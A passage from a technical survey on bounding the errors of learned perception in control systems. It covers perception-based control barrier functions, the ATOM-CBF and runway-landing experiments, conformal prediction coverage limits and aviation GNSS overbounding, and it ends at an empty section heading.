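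Kermode estimated this bias from the training labels and added it as a separate term, which brought the coverage close to nominal. But Kermode devised the correction after seeing the failures, so the good coverage is weak evidence that a similar term would work on a new material. On the glass street, the labels contain the same mistake as the predictions, so no calculation on the labels could reveal it.

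### Whether a bound needs the split

The experiments above support Gillis and Trappenberg's view that the split between noise and model uncertainty is a modelling convention. On Acrobot, the noise estimate included error from the model's poor fit. In the ship data, Guth and colleagues' noise estimate generally rose with the dropout rate, even though the sea conditions had not changed.

The distinction between noise and model uncertainty does not matter for a single prediction. The fog and the unfamiliar scene have the same total standard deviation, and the same limit of 6.03 m holds equally well in both. Guth and colleagues also regard total uncertainty as the relevant quantity for reliability.

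But the split between noise and model uncertainty matters when a limit has to cover a combination of predictions. Suppose the car averages the distance to a stationary object over ten images. If the noise is independent from image to image, its standard deviation in fog falls from 2.0 m to 0.63 m, and the three-standard-deviation limit on the average falls to about 2 m. In the unfamiliar scene, the networks make the same error in every image, so the limit stays at 6 m. The total uncertainty for each image is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

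Separating the two parts also helps in deciding how to narrow a limit that is too wide. If the model error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, nine times as many training images of the unfamiliar scene would reduce its limit from 6 m to about 2 m. The same increase in images of fog would barely change the limit for fog, so a radar would be a better investment there. Guth and colleagues therefore recommend using the model term, not the total, to choose which new simulations to run.

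These decisions require a split that reflects how the errors behave, and a network's outputs do not reliably provide one. If the "noise" in fog were really misfit, as in Acrobot, averaging ten images would reduce the computed limit to 2 m without reducing the error, and about a third of the averages would be off by more than that limit. A cautious engineer would use the total uncertainty and assume that averaging cancels none of it, until a test on repeated images shows how much it does cancel.

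## Learned perception in a control loop

A robot's controller acts on the output of its perception network, and the action determines what the camera sees next, so one error can lead to others. If a depth network places a wall too far away in a static test, the error affects only that image. A car that speeds up because of the same error soon sees the wall from a distance and angle that the network may handle worse. Its controller needs an error bound that holds at every state the car may reach, so an average or a high quantile of the error is not enough.

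### An error at a single point

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) demonstrates this with a small example, given here with simple numbers. A vehicle moves along a line, and without control its distance from the origin doubles at every step: $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$. The perception module reports the correct position between −1 m and 1 m, except at exactly 0.4 m. There, and at 1 m and beyond, it reports 0. The controller applies $u_k = -2\hat x_k + w_k$, where $\hat x_k$ is the perceived position and $w_k$ is the next waypoint. When the perceived position is correct, the vehicle reaches the waypoint in one step.

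| Step | True position (m) | Perceived position (m) | Next waypoint (m) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, the controller should apply −0.6 to reach the waypoint at 0.2 m. Because it perceives the vehicle at the origin, it applies 0.2 instead, and the vehicle lands on the edge of the region where perception works. From there the distance keeps doubling forever, even though every waypoint was well inside the region.

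A test at random positions between −1 m and 1 m would almost certainly find no error, since the chance of drawing exactly 0.4 m is zero. Real errors usually cover more than one position. If this one covered 1 mm of the 2 m interval, a random position would fall within it once in 2,000 images on average, or about once a minute at 30 images a second.

Dean and Recht then prove a bound that holds at every point for a simple predictor that averages the labels of training images similar to the current one. The proof requires a limit on how fast the position can change as the image changes, and training data that densely cover the region. With $T$ training samples, the loss in control performance from using the learned predictor instead of perfect perception falls as $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $p$ is the number of state variables that affect the image. Halving this loss takes 32 times as much data for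 one variable, 64 times for two and 1,024 times for six.

The exponent depends on $p$ rather than on the number of pixels, which makes a bound for images possible. The bound relies on each state always producing the same image. If fog or a low sun can change the image, they also count as variables, and the training data have to cover them just as densely.

### How a controller uses the bound

A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. The controller keeps the system safe by limiting how fast $h$ falls, for example to a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of its current value. A safety filter enforces this limit by changing the intended control as little as possible. Suppose a car has to stay at least 2 m from a wall at distance $d$. With $h = d - 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the highest permitted speed toward the wall is $0.5(d-2)$,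 which is 5 m/s at 12 m and zero at 2 m.

The filter needs the true state, but the controller has only an estimate $\hat x$. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for the difference. Write the rate of change of $h$ as $p(x) + q(x)\cdot u$, where $u$ is the control, and let $L_p$, $L_q$ and $L_{\alpha h}$ be Lipschitz constants for $p$, $q$ and $\alpha h$. If the perception error is at most $\varepsilon$, the control has to satisfy

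$$p(\hat x) + q(\hat x)\cdot u + \alpha h(\hat x) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\big(L_p + L_{\alpha h} + L_q\|u\|\big).$$

The left-hand side can change between the estimated state and the true state by at most the amount on the right. It is therefore still at least zero at the true state, which is the ordinary safety condition.

The margin grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For the car, the condition becomes a speed limit of $0.5(\hat d - 2 - \varepsilon)$. At a perceived distance of 12 m, the limit is 4.5 m/s for an error bound of 1 m, 3 m/s for 4 m, and zero for 10 m. If the engineer assumes 1 m but the network always places the wall 4 m too far away, the filter permits a speed of $0.5(d+1)$ at a true distance $d$, and the car hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

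If $\varepsilon$ is too large, there may be no control that satisfies the condition, so implementations usually allow violations with a large penalty, which gives up the strict guarantee. The constants also have to be true upper bounds, but Dean and colleagues estimate theirs from the steepest slopes on a grid of states.

The robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A kernel method trained on 800 images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt, and the filter assumed an error of at most 0.2. From the same starting point, the vehicle left the safe set with an ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the robust one. The largest error was 0.183 in the unsafe run, which is within the assumed bound, and 0.201 in the safe run, which is slightly above it.

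### Bounds from slopes and from fitted errors

The theorem takes $\varepsilon$ as given, and engineers have tried several ways to supply it. One is to measure how fast the error grows near the training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, apply the slope argument behind the earlier Lipschitz bounds to the perception error itself. At a state $x$ near a training state $x_d$, the error is at most the known error at $x_d$ plus $S\,\|x-x_d\|$, where $S$ limits the slope of the error around $x_d$. They estimate $S$ by sampling more states around each training state and taking the largest slope observed, $\hat S$. Samples can miss the steepest direction, so they prove a correction. If every state in the neighbourhood is within $\eta$ of a sample, and the true steepest slope occurs at least $\tau$ away from $x_d$, then

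$$S \le \hat S\left(1+\frac{\eta}{\tau}\right) + L\,\frac{\eta}{\tau},$$

where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the error itself. Take an observed slope of 0.2, samples within 0.05 m and $\tau$ = 0.5 m. The corrected slope is 0.32 if $L = 1$ and 1.22 if $L = 10$. The unknown constant matters more than the measurement, as it did for the network bounds of Ataei and colleagues. In the example of the vehicle on a line, the error jumps at 0.4 m, so no finite $L$ exists and the observed slope would be zero.

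This bound holds only near the training data, so the controller has to keep the system there, which in turn requires small errors. Both conditions can be met if the error grows slowly enough with distance from the training data. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m at the training states and grows by at most $S$ metres per metre away from them. If the controller keeps the system within $0.5 + 2e$ metres of those states, where $e$ is the error limit, then $e = 0.1 + S(0.5 + 2e)$. With $S = 0.32$, this gives $e = 0.72$ m. With $S$ at 0.5 or above, no positive $e$ satisfies the equation, because each increase in error lets the system move far enough away to add at least as much error again.

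Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, fit a statistical model to the perception errors instead. They run the perception module at known states and record the difference between the true and perceived states. A Gaussian process then predicts this difference from the perceived state. Its noise level also depends on the perceived state and represents the ambiguity that arises because several true states can produce the same perceived state. The predictions define an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. Sun and colleagues then train a controller and a barrier function to handle this uncertainty, and collect more samples where the training fails.

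Because the model learns from measured errors, it can correct a bias that every member of an ensemble shares. But its only input is the perceived state, so a car that perceives a wall at 20 m gets the same ellipsoid in fog as in clear air. If the samples contain no fog, the ellipsoid does not allow for it. The high-probability bound also depends on the errors following a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, and therefore having light tails.

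### ATOM-CBF

An uncertainty score computed from the current image can respond to fog. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, turn such a score into an error bound and use it in the measurement-robust filter. They take calibration data like the training data, with known true states, and divide each error by the epistemic uncertainty score $U$ for the same input. The largest ratio becomes the multiplier $\varphi$, computed separately for each state variable. For a new input $y$, the bound is

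$$\varepsilon(y) = \|\varphi\,U(y)\|,$$

so the filter becomes more cautious whenever the score rises. In the terms used so far, $\varphi$ is the largest standardized error on the calibration data, with the score in place of the standard deviation. Whatever guarantee a largest calibration ratio gives on familiar inputs, Yun and Azizan acknowledge that it fails on unfamiliar ones, and they describe their safety assurances as empirical.

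They tried two scores. One is the variance of five networks' predictions. The other, SCOD, uses only one network and measures how much the network's sensitivity to its parameters at the new input differs from the pattern on the training data.

The first test used a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner. The car had to reach a goal directly behind an obstacle, and a network estimated the obstacle's distance and its direction relative to the car's heading. The network had trained only on circular obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m, but the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. Each column covers 1,000 runs with these unfamiliar obstacles.

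| Outcome | Ordinary filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Stopped moving | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distance within the margin | not reported | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| True direction within the margin | not reported | 54.4% | 99.99% |

The ordinary filter had no collisions with the familiar circles, so the unfamiliar shapes caused the difference. Neither version of ATOM-CBF had any collisions. If the runs were independent, 1,000 runs without a collision put the collision rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

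But the margins did not bound the errors. With SCOD, the true distance was outside the margin at about four out of five time steps. The filter combines the distance and direction margins into one number, but the combined margin is only 11% larger than the distance margin alone, so it would have failed nearly as often. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their goal.

The geometry of the task probably explains part of the success. The barrier function requires the car to point away from a circle around the obstacle, so the condition depends mainly on direction. For an obstacle with a radius of 1.2 m, mistaking a distance of 5 m for 6 m changes the required angle by only about 2 degrees. Underestimating the distance also does no harm here. A controller that had to stop the car just short of the obstacle would depend far more on the distance, and the same margins might not protect it.

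### Why the ensemble version stopped moving

On familiar obstacles, the two scores gave similar margins. At the average score, the distance margin was 0.16 m with SCOD and 0.18 m with the ensemble. On unfamiliar obstacles, the SCOD score rose to about 2.5 times its average on familiar obstacles, while the ensemble score often rose tenfold or more. A tenfold rise in the ensemble score gives margins of 1.8 m for distance and about 55 degrees for direction.

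Part of the reason is that the ensemble score is a variance, so if the networks' predictions move five times as far apart, the score and the margin grow 25-fold. The standard deviation would have grown only fivefold, although the multiplier would have been different too.

Under the robust condition, a large margin can stop a car completely. Each unit of control can raise the left-hand side by at most $\|q\|$, but it raises the right-hand side by $\varepsilon L_q$. Yun and Azizan used $L_q = 0.4$, and $\|q\|$ is about 1 unless the obstacle is very close. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 2.5, any movement, even turning away from the obstacle, makes the condition harder to satisfy. The ensemble's margin reaches this value when its score is about 12 times the familiar average. SCOD's combined margin was typically about 0.44.

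The ensemble was also slightly better than SCOD at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, with an AUC of 0.997 versus 0.956. But its margin was so large that most of the cars couldn't reach their goal, and it still failed to cover the true distance 30% of the time.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a colour camera. Its network had trained on a sphere in high-contrast scenes, and the test used a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog. A controller deliberately steered the robot towards a collision. In 100 runs per filter, the robot collided in 97 with the ordinary filter and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. But the robot had no goal to reach, so standing still would have counted as a success. Yun and Azizan do not report how often the margins covered the errors in this test.

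### The calibration points that the method removes

Before taking the largest ratio, Yun and Azizan remove every calibration point whose uncertainty score is more than one standard deviation from the mean, about 15% of the points for the car and 22% to 30% for the four-legged robot. They do this because a few points have a very low score but a noticeable error, which would make the largest ratio, and so every margin, very large.

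Such a point is a direct counterexample to the bound. If its ratio exceeds $\varphi$, its error exceeds $\varphi U$, on data from the same distribution as the training data. Removing it from the calibration set makes the bound smaller but does not prevent similar inputs in use, where the filter has no way to remove them. For the car with SCOD, Yun and Azizan varied how far from the mean a score could be before they removed the point:

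| Points kept | Distance multiplier | Reached the goal | Stopped moving | True distance within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 standard deviation | 0.037 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 20.6% |
| Within 2 | 0.040 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Within 4 | 0.040 | 90.3% | 9.7% | 26.8% |
| Within 5 (same multiplier as with all points) | 0.086 | 28.3% | 71.7% | 57.3% |

No setting led to a collision. The multiplier more than doubles in the last row, so at least one familiar input had an error 2.3 times the margin the method would have given it. This input's score was four to five standard deviations from the mean. The error was only 6 to 12 cm if the score was low, as Yun and Azizan's explanation implies, but more than 60 cm if it was high. The counterexample may therefore be harmless in practice, but the rule depends only on the score, so it would also have removed a confident error of several metres.

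The rule also removes points with unusually *high* scores, which are the calibration data most like the unfamiliar inputs the method is meant for. The multiplier for the car comes from SCOD scores between 3.6 and 5.0, but the filter applies it to scores averaging around 11. Nothing in the calibration data shows that errors keep growing in proportion to the score at those higher values.

Yun and Azizan assume the sensor has no random noise and leave noise to other work, so their score covers only one of the two kinds of uncertainty that a bound must account for.

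### Checking predictions against known geometry

A perception system can sometimes detect its own errors by checking whether its outputs are consistent with one another. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use this kind of check to monitor an aircraft landing system. A network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The system can then calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners and the runway's known dimensions.

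Because the predicted standard deviations may be far too small on unfamiliar images, the system uses a check adapted from satellite navigation receivers, which use it to find faulty satellite signals. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners and calculates where the corners would appear from there. It then divides each difference between the predicted and calculated corners by the predicted standard deviation. The sum of the squares of these ratios measures how badly the predicted corners fit the best-matching view of the runway.

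Four corners have eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so the fit leaves two degrees of freedom. If the errors are Gaussian and the standard deviations are correct, the sum $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 images.

On 1,261 validation images, the sums closely followed the theoretical distribution. The network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical system might enlarge the predicted standard deviations by about 20%. Without this correction, the threshold of 13.8 would give about eight false alarms per 1,000 images, or one every four seconds at 30 images a second. Valentin and colleagues also moved the far end of the runway 184 m from its true location to imitate a mistake they had seen the network make. The sums for these faulty cases were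 clearly separate from the normal ones.

This is strong evidence that the check detects one kind of gross error, in which some corners are wrong and the others are right. It cannot detect errors that agree with each other. If the four predicted corners are exactly where they would appear from 200 m further away, the fit returns that wrong position with no discrepancy. Valentin and colleagues note that the check gets weaker as the errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors are undetectable. Even when the errors are independent, the fit absorbs six of the eight error components, so on average only a quarter of the total squared error, in standardized units, remains visible.

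A controller also needs the uncertainty in metres rather than pixels. An earlier study, *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024), compared ways to convert it. A linear approximation was about 100 times as fast as the alternatives and usually well calibrated, but overconfident in some cases. At low altitude, the calculated position becomes very sensitive to small errors in the corner positions, so a bound in pixels can become a much wider bound in metres just before touchdown.

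Depth networks can use a similar check, because a stationary object should stay in the same place as the camera moves. In *UfM\**, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) compare a network's depth predictions for the same region from different viewpoints and treat the disagreement as uncertainty. Combined with a learned noise variance, this improved average calibration by 24% to 28% over an ensemble on unfamiliar indoor scenes, using 3% of the ensemble's energy. They note that the method misses errors that are the same from every viewpoint. It would miss the glass shopfronts described earlier if the network placed the glass at the same wrong location in every image.

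### Perception contracts and the meaning of a safe run

A *perception contract* is based on how much perception error the controller can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a set of permitted perception outputs for each true state, subject to two conditions. The actual output must always be in the set, which they call conformance, and the controller must keep the system safe for every output in the set. Control theory methods can often prove the second condition. Conformance is a claim about a neural network's worst-case error, and engineers check it on data.

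A car's true state is unknown while it is moving, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract and estimate, for each perception output, the set of true states that could have produced it. The set is the range of predictions from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary randomly from one pass to the next. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set. If the car ahead appears to be 20 m away but the set runs from 14 m to 22 m, the controller brakes as if the distance were 14 m.

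The test simulated cruise control with lane keeping, using three controllers on three road shapes in six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With the learned perception, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%) and kept the original nine safe. It increased completion time by only 2.8% on average, so it did not make the runs safe by stopping the car.

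Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had been outside the estimated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If time steps were independent, the chance of going 100 steps without a miss would be about one in 10,000. Misses probably cluster, but many of the 33 successful drives likely had some too. A miss therefore explains why safety was no longer guaranteed, but doesn't fully explain why those 12 drives failed.

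The choice of controller seems to have mattered a great deal. All three controllers used the same perception networks and the same method for estimating the set, and each had 15 unsafe combinations to recover. One still failed in nine of them, another in three and the third in none. An engineer who had tested only the third might have concluded that the estimated sets were reliable.

If a system with a measurement-robust filter leaves the safe set even though the filter's other assumptions held, the error must have exceeded its bound at some point. If the system stays safe, the controller could tolerate the errors it met in the states it visited, but those errors may have been far larger than the bound, as they were for the racing car. Repeated safe runs can put an upper bound on the collision rate for the same controller under the same conditions, but not on the error at states those runs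 never reached. For example, the vehicle on the line would pass any number of runs whose positions did not include 0.4 m, then fail on the first run with waypoints at 0.4 m and 0.2 m.

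## Calibrated bounds: conformal prediction and aviation overbounding

Engineers can use errors on held-out data to turn a predicted standard deviation into an interval that contains the true value at a known rate. Conformal prediction does this without assuming a shape for the error distribution, but the amount of held-out data limits how low a miss rate it can guarantee. Aviation engineers need to bound errors that are too rare to count, so they assume a shape for the distribution's tail and deliberately make it too wide.

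### Conformal prediction with standardized errors

Conformal prediction starts with a trained depth network and a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that were not used to train it. Each case's score is its standardized error, and $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ scores. The interval for a new input $x$ is $\mu(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$. With 99 calibration cases and a target coverage of 95%, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 2.6, a prediction of 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m gives an interval from 17.4 m to 22.6 m.

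The proof of coverage requires only *exchangeability*: every ordering of the $n$ calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. It is at most $q$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$, so

$$P\big(|y-\mu(x)| \le q\,\sigma(x)\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

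Ties can only raise this probability. To get coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, the engineer sets $k$ to $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up to a whole number.

The proof does not require the standard deviation to be accurate. If $\sigma(x)$ were a random number, the coverage would be the same, but many intervals would be far wider than necessary. Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling* that multiplying every $\sigma(x)$ by a constant does not change the intervals, because $q$ is divided by the same constant.

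Conformal prediction can therefore also convert scores that are not in units of error into error intervals. *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues, 2022) used the distance between a structure's internal features in the network and those of known structures to set an interval for the structure's energy. The intervals were calibrated and fairly narrow when the test and calibration structures came from the same distribution.

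### How rare a miss the data can support

A bound set at the largest of the $n$ scores covers a new case with probability at least $n/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration cases, the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Guaranteeing any smaller rate would require $k$ = 1,000, but there are only 999 scores, so the interval becomes infinite. For the same reason, 95% coverage in the force tests by Zaverkin and colleagues requires at least 19 structures. The multiplier in ATOM-CBF was the largest calibration ratio. It would have had the $n/(n+1)$ guarantee for each state variable on familiar inputs if Yun and Azizan had not removed calibration points.

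The 1-in-1,000 figure is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the coverage for one particular set. With 999 cases and the largest score as the multiplier, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds $p$ is $(1-p)^{999}$, if the scores have a continuous distribution. At $p$ = 0.1%, this is 37%, so more than a third of engineers who follow the procedure correctly get an interval that misses more than 1 time in 1,000.

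By the *rule of three*, if a limit holds in all $n$ independent tests, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This follows from the earlier calculation for the test maximum, because the chance of no failures at failure rate $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% at $p \approx \ln(20)/n \approx 3/n$.

| Miss rate | Cases needed for a finite conformal interval | Cases without a failure for 95% confidence |
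|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |
| 2 in 10 million | 4,999,999 | about 15 million |

Collecting 15 million independent cases at one per second would take almost six months. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a real test would take longer.

Engineers with extra data can get a tighter bound by using a score below the largest one. For a miss rate of at most 5% with 99.9999% confidence, the largest of 277 scores is enough, but for Gaussian errors it is typically about 3.0 standard deviations. Mirasierra and colleagues recommend using the 51st largest of 2,065 scores, which gives the same guarantee at about 2.25 standard deviations. The exact limit for a 5% miss rate is 1.96 standard deviations.

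Pasche and colleagues extrapolate beyond the sample-size limit by assuming that the largest calibration scores follow the generalized Pareto distribution described earlier. Suppose 5% of scores exceed 2, and the fitted scale is 0.5. The score exceeded with probability one in a million is then 7.4 if the shape parameter $\xi$ is 0, 21 if it is 0.2, and 56 if it is 1/3. With 1,000 calibration cases, only 50 scores exceed the threshold, and the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.17, so it is hard to tell these values of $\xi$ apart.

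Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the extrapolated score, and prove that coverage holds if that confidence interval is valid. In their application to river flow, ordinary conformal intervals were either infinite or missed the true value too often, and the extrapolated ones had better coverage. But whether the confidence interval is valid depends on whether the tail beyond the data has the assumed shape.

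### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage does not depend on the size of a miss. In the example with 99 calibration cases, the four largest scores could be 3 or 3,000 without changing the interval.

Coverage is also an average over inputs. Mirasierra and colleagues give an example in which the errors are Gaussian with variance $7x^2+3$, for $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. Their procedure, applied to absolute errors, gives a limit of 10.77 for every input. Errors almost never exceed this limit near $x=0$, where 3.4 would be enough for 95% coverage, but they exceed it about 11% of the time at the ends of the range. Dividing the absolute errors by an accurate $\sigma(x)$ fixes this, but an inaccurate $\sigma(x)$ can leave the misses concentrated in one region.

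A guarantee at every input is impossible without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for a method whose coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every input, whatever the data distribution. If the inputs vary continuously, the expected length of the method's intervals is infinite at almost every input. The calibration data almost never include the exact input $x$, so they cannot rule out that the outcome jumps to an extreme value in a tiny region around it. The kernel bounds described earlier avoid this problem because a limit on the function norm excludes such jumps.

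Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs. A crude solution is to lower the overall miss rate to $\alpha\delta$, since a group with a miss rate above $\alpha$ would by itself push the overall rate above $\alpha\delta$. They prove that no method that meets this goal can produce substantially shorter intervals. With the crude solution, 99.9% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of inputs requires an overall miss rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes at least 99,999 calibration cases.

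Guarantees are easier to obtain for a few groups that the engineer chooses in advance. Calibrating separately for fog, night and clear daylight gives each condition its own coverage guarantee, but 99.9% coverage then requires at least 999 calibration cases from fog alone.

The guarantee applies to the measured label, including its noise. To bound the error against the true value behind noisy labels, an engineer would need the conditional mean or median, for which *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results.

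Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, which most weakens guarantees that misses will be rare. If errors are Gaussian, they exceed a calibrated limit of 3.29 standard deviations in 1 case in 1,000. If errors on unfamiliar inputs are twice as large as the reported standard deviation implies, they exceed that limit in 1 case in 10.

Some methods adjust to drifting data. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) describes one that aims for a lower miss rate after each miss and a slightly higher one after each success. With a long-run target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate it aims for from 1% to about 0.5%, and 99 successes bring it back. This controls the share of misses in the long run. But the method has to learn the true value after each prediction, and it widens the intervals only after a miss, which may be too late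 to prevent a car crash.

### Learned scales and separate tails

A single multiplier cannot correct a standard deviation that is too small for some inputs and too large for others. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, trained a small network to choose a multiplier for each atom from a description of its surroundings. They applied it to the force uncertainties of MACE-MP-0, a large pretrained model of materials. On lithium chloride, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.386. A single conformal multiplier left it unchanged, a separate multiplier for each of four groups of atoms raised it to 0.420, and the learned multipliers raised it to 0.589.

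The learned multipliers also helped on atoms absent from calibration. When Ho and colleagues calibrated on catalyst surfaces without platinum and tested on surfaces with it, the correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.677. In a simulation, they also checked how often the most uncertain snapshot in a set had the largest force error. This rose from 30% to 70% for sets of three snapshots and from 0% to 50% for sets of five. These percentages are rough, since they could come from ten or fewer trials each.

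These gains come without the coverage guarantee. Ho and colleagues train the multipliers to bring the scaled uncertainty close to the actual error. With equal weights on all atoms, the best scaled uncertainty is the median error, which half of the errors exceed. They put more weight on large errors, which raises the scaled uncertainty, but not to a level with known coverage. An engineer could restore the guarantee by treating the rescaled uncertainty as a new $\sigma(x)$ and applying ordinary conformal prediction with fresh calibration data.

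A different weakness is that a two-sided interval may have all its misses on the dangerous side. For a braking car, a wall nearer than the interval's lower end is far worse than one beyond its upper end. Cuonzo and Deliu calibrate each end separately, using signed errors, and take the overlap of the two one-sided intervals. An engineer could allow misses in 0.1% of cases on the near side and 0.9% on the far side, for a total of at most 1%. The stricter side determines how much data is needed, so this interval needs 999 calibration cases, compared with 99 for an ordinary 99% interval. In simulations, separate calibration controlled the miss rate on each side better than standard conformal intervals did, especially with skewed data.

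### Overbounding in satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver computes its position from measured distances to several satellites. These measurements contain errors from delays in the ionosphere and troposphere, and from *multipath*, which occurs when signals bounce off buildings or the ground. The position error is a weighted sum of these errors. The receiver combines a standard deviation for each source into one for the position, then multiplies it by a fixed factor to get a *protection level*, a bound on the position error. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit for a landing, the pilot cannot use the system for that landing.

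Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* defines *integrity risk* as the maximum allowable probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit without a warning. International Civil Aviation Organization standards set it at 2 in 10 million per approach for Category I landings, the least demanding class of precision approach. Some researchers test their methods at lower rates, such as one in a billion in *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed Error Bounding* (2024). Conformal prediction would need data from about five million independent approaches to give a finite bound at the Category I rate.

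Aviation engineers therefore choose a standard deviation that is large enough for a Gaussian to cover the rare errors. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) gives the condition. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the real errors and $\Phi$ that of a standard Gaussian, the overbound is the smallest $\sigma$ with

$$\Phi(x/\sigma) \ge F(x) \;\text{ for } x<0, \qquad \Phi(x/\sigma) \le F(x) \;\text{ for } x\ge 0.$$

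The Gaussian then has at least as much probability beyond every threshold, on both sides, as the real errors.

An overbound can be much larger than the true standard deviation. In the earlier haze example, the true overall standard deviation is 1 m, but the overbound is 5 m, the standard deviation in haze. Far enough out, any narrower Gaussian falls below the real tail. No Gaussian overbounds a Student t distribution, whose power-law tail eventually exceeds any Gaussian's. The condition also covers only errors in normal operation, so receivers need separate checks for hardware faults.

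### Why the bound must survive addition

Adding the intervals for individual errors does not guarantee the same coverage for their sum. Suppose each of ten independent errors is zero 99% of the time and 10 m otherwise. An interval of zero width covers each error 99% of the time, but the sum is nonzero 9.6% of the time. It is safe to divide the 1% miss rate equally, allowing each error 0.1%. Each interval must then reach 10 m, which gives a limit of 100 m for the sum. But the sum exceeds 10 m only 0.4% of the time, so a 10 m limit would have been enough for 99% coverage.

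Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* explains that overbounds can be added if the errors are independent and all the distributions, real and bounding, are symmetric about zero with a single peak. For two errors $a$ and $b$, with $a$ fixed, the probability that $|a+b| \le x$ is the probability that $b$ falls in a window of width $2x$ centred on $-a$. Because $b$ has a single peak at zero, this probability never rises as $|a|$ grows. Replacing $a$ with its overbound makes large values of $|a|$ more likely, so the sum is less likely to stay within $x$. The same argument then applies to $b$. If $b$ had two peaks, at −1 m and 1 m, a larger $|a|$ could make a small sum more likely, and the proof would fail.

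A Gaussian is convenient because the sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances. *Principal Gaussian Overbound* notes that it also needs only one number per error source, which suits the limited bandwidth for sending bounds to aircraft. That paper's bound uses one Gaussian for the core of the distribution and another for the tail. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) reports that this two-part bound is tighter than a single Gaussian for heavy-tailed errors and still holds when errors are added together.

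The errors must be independent, and in robots they often aren't. *Overbounding GNSS/INS Integration with Unknown Gauss-Markov Error Parameters* (2020) warns that overbounding the error at each point in time does not guarantee a bound when a filter combines measurements over time, because their errors are correlated. A depth network that repeats a mistake in ten consecutive images poses the same problem.

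### Networks that output overbounds

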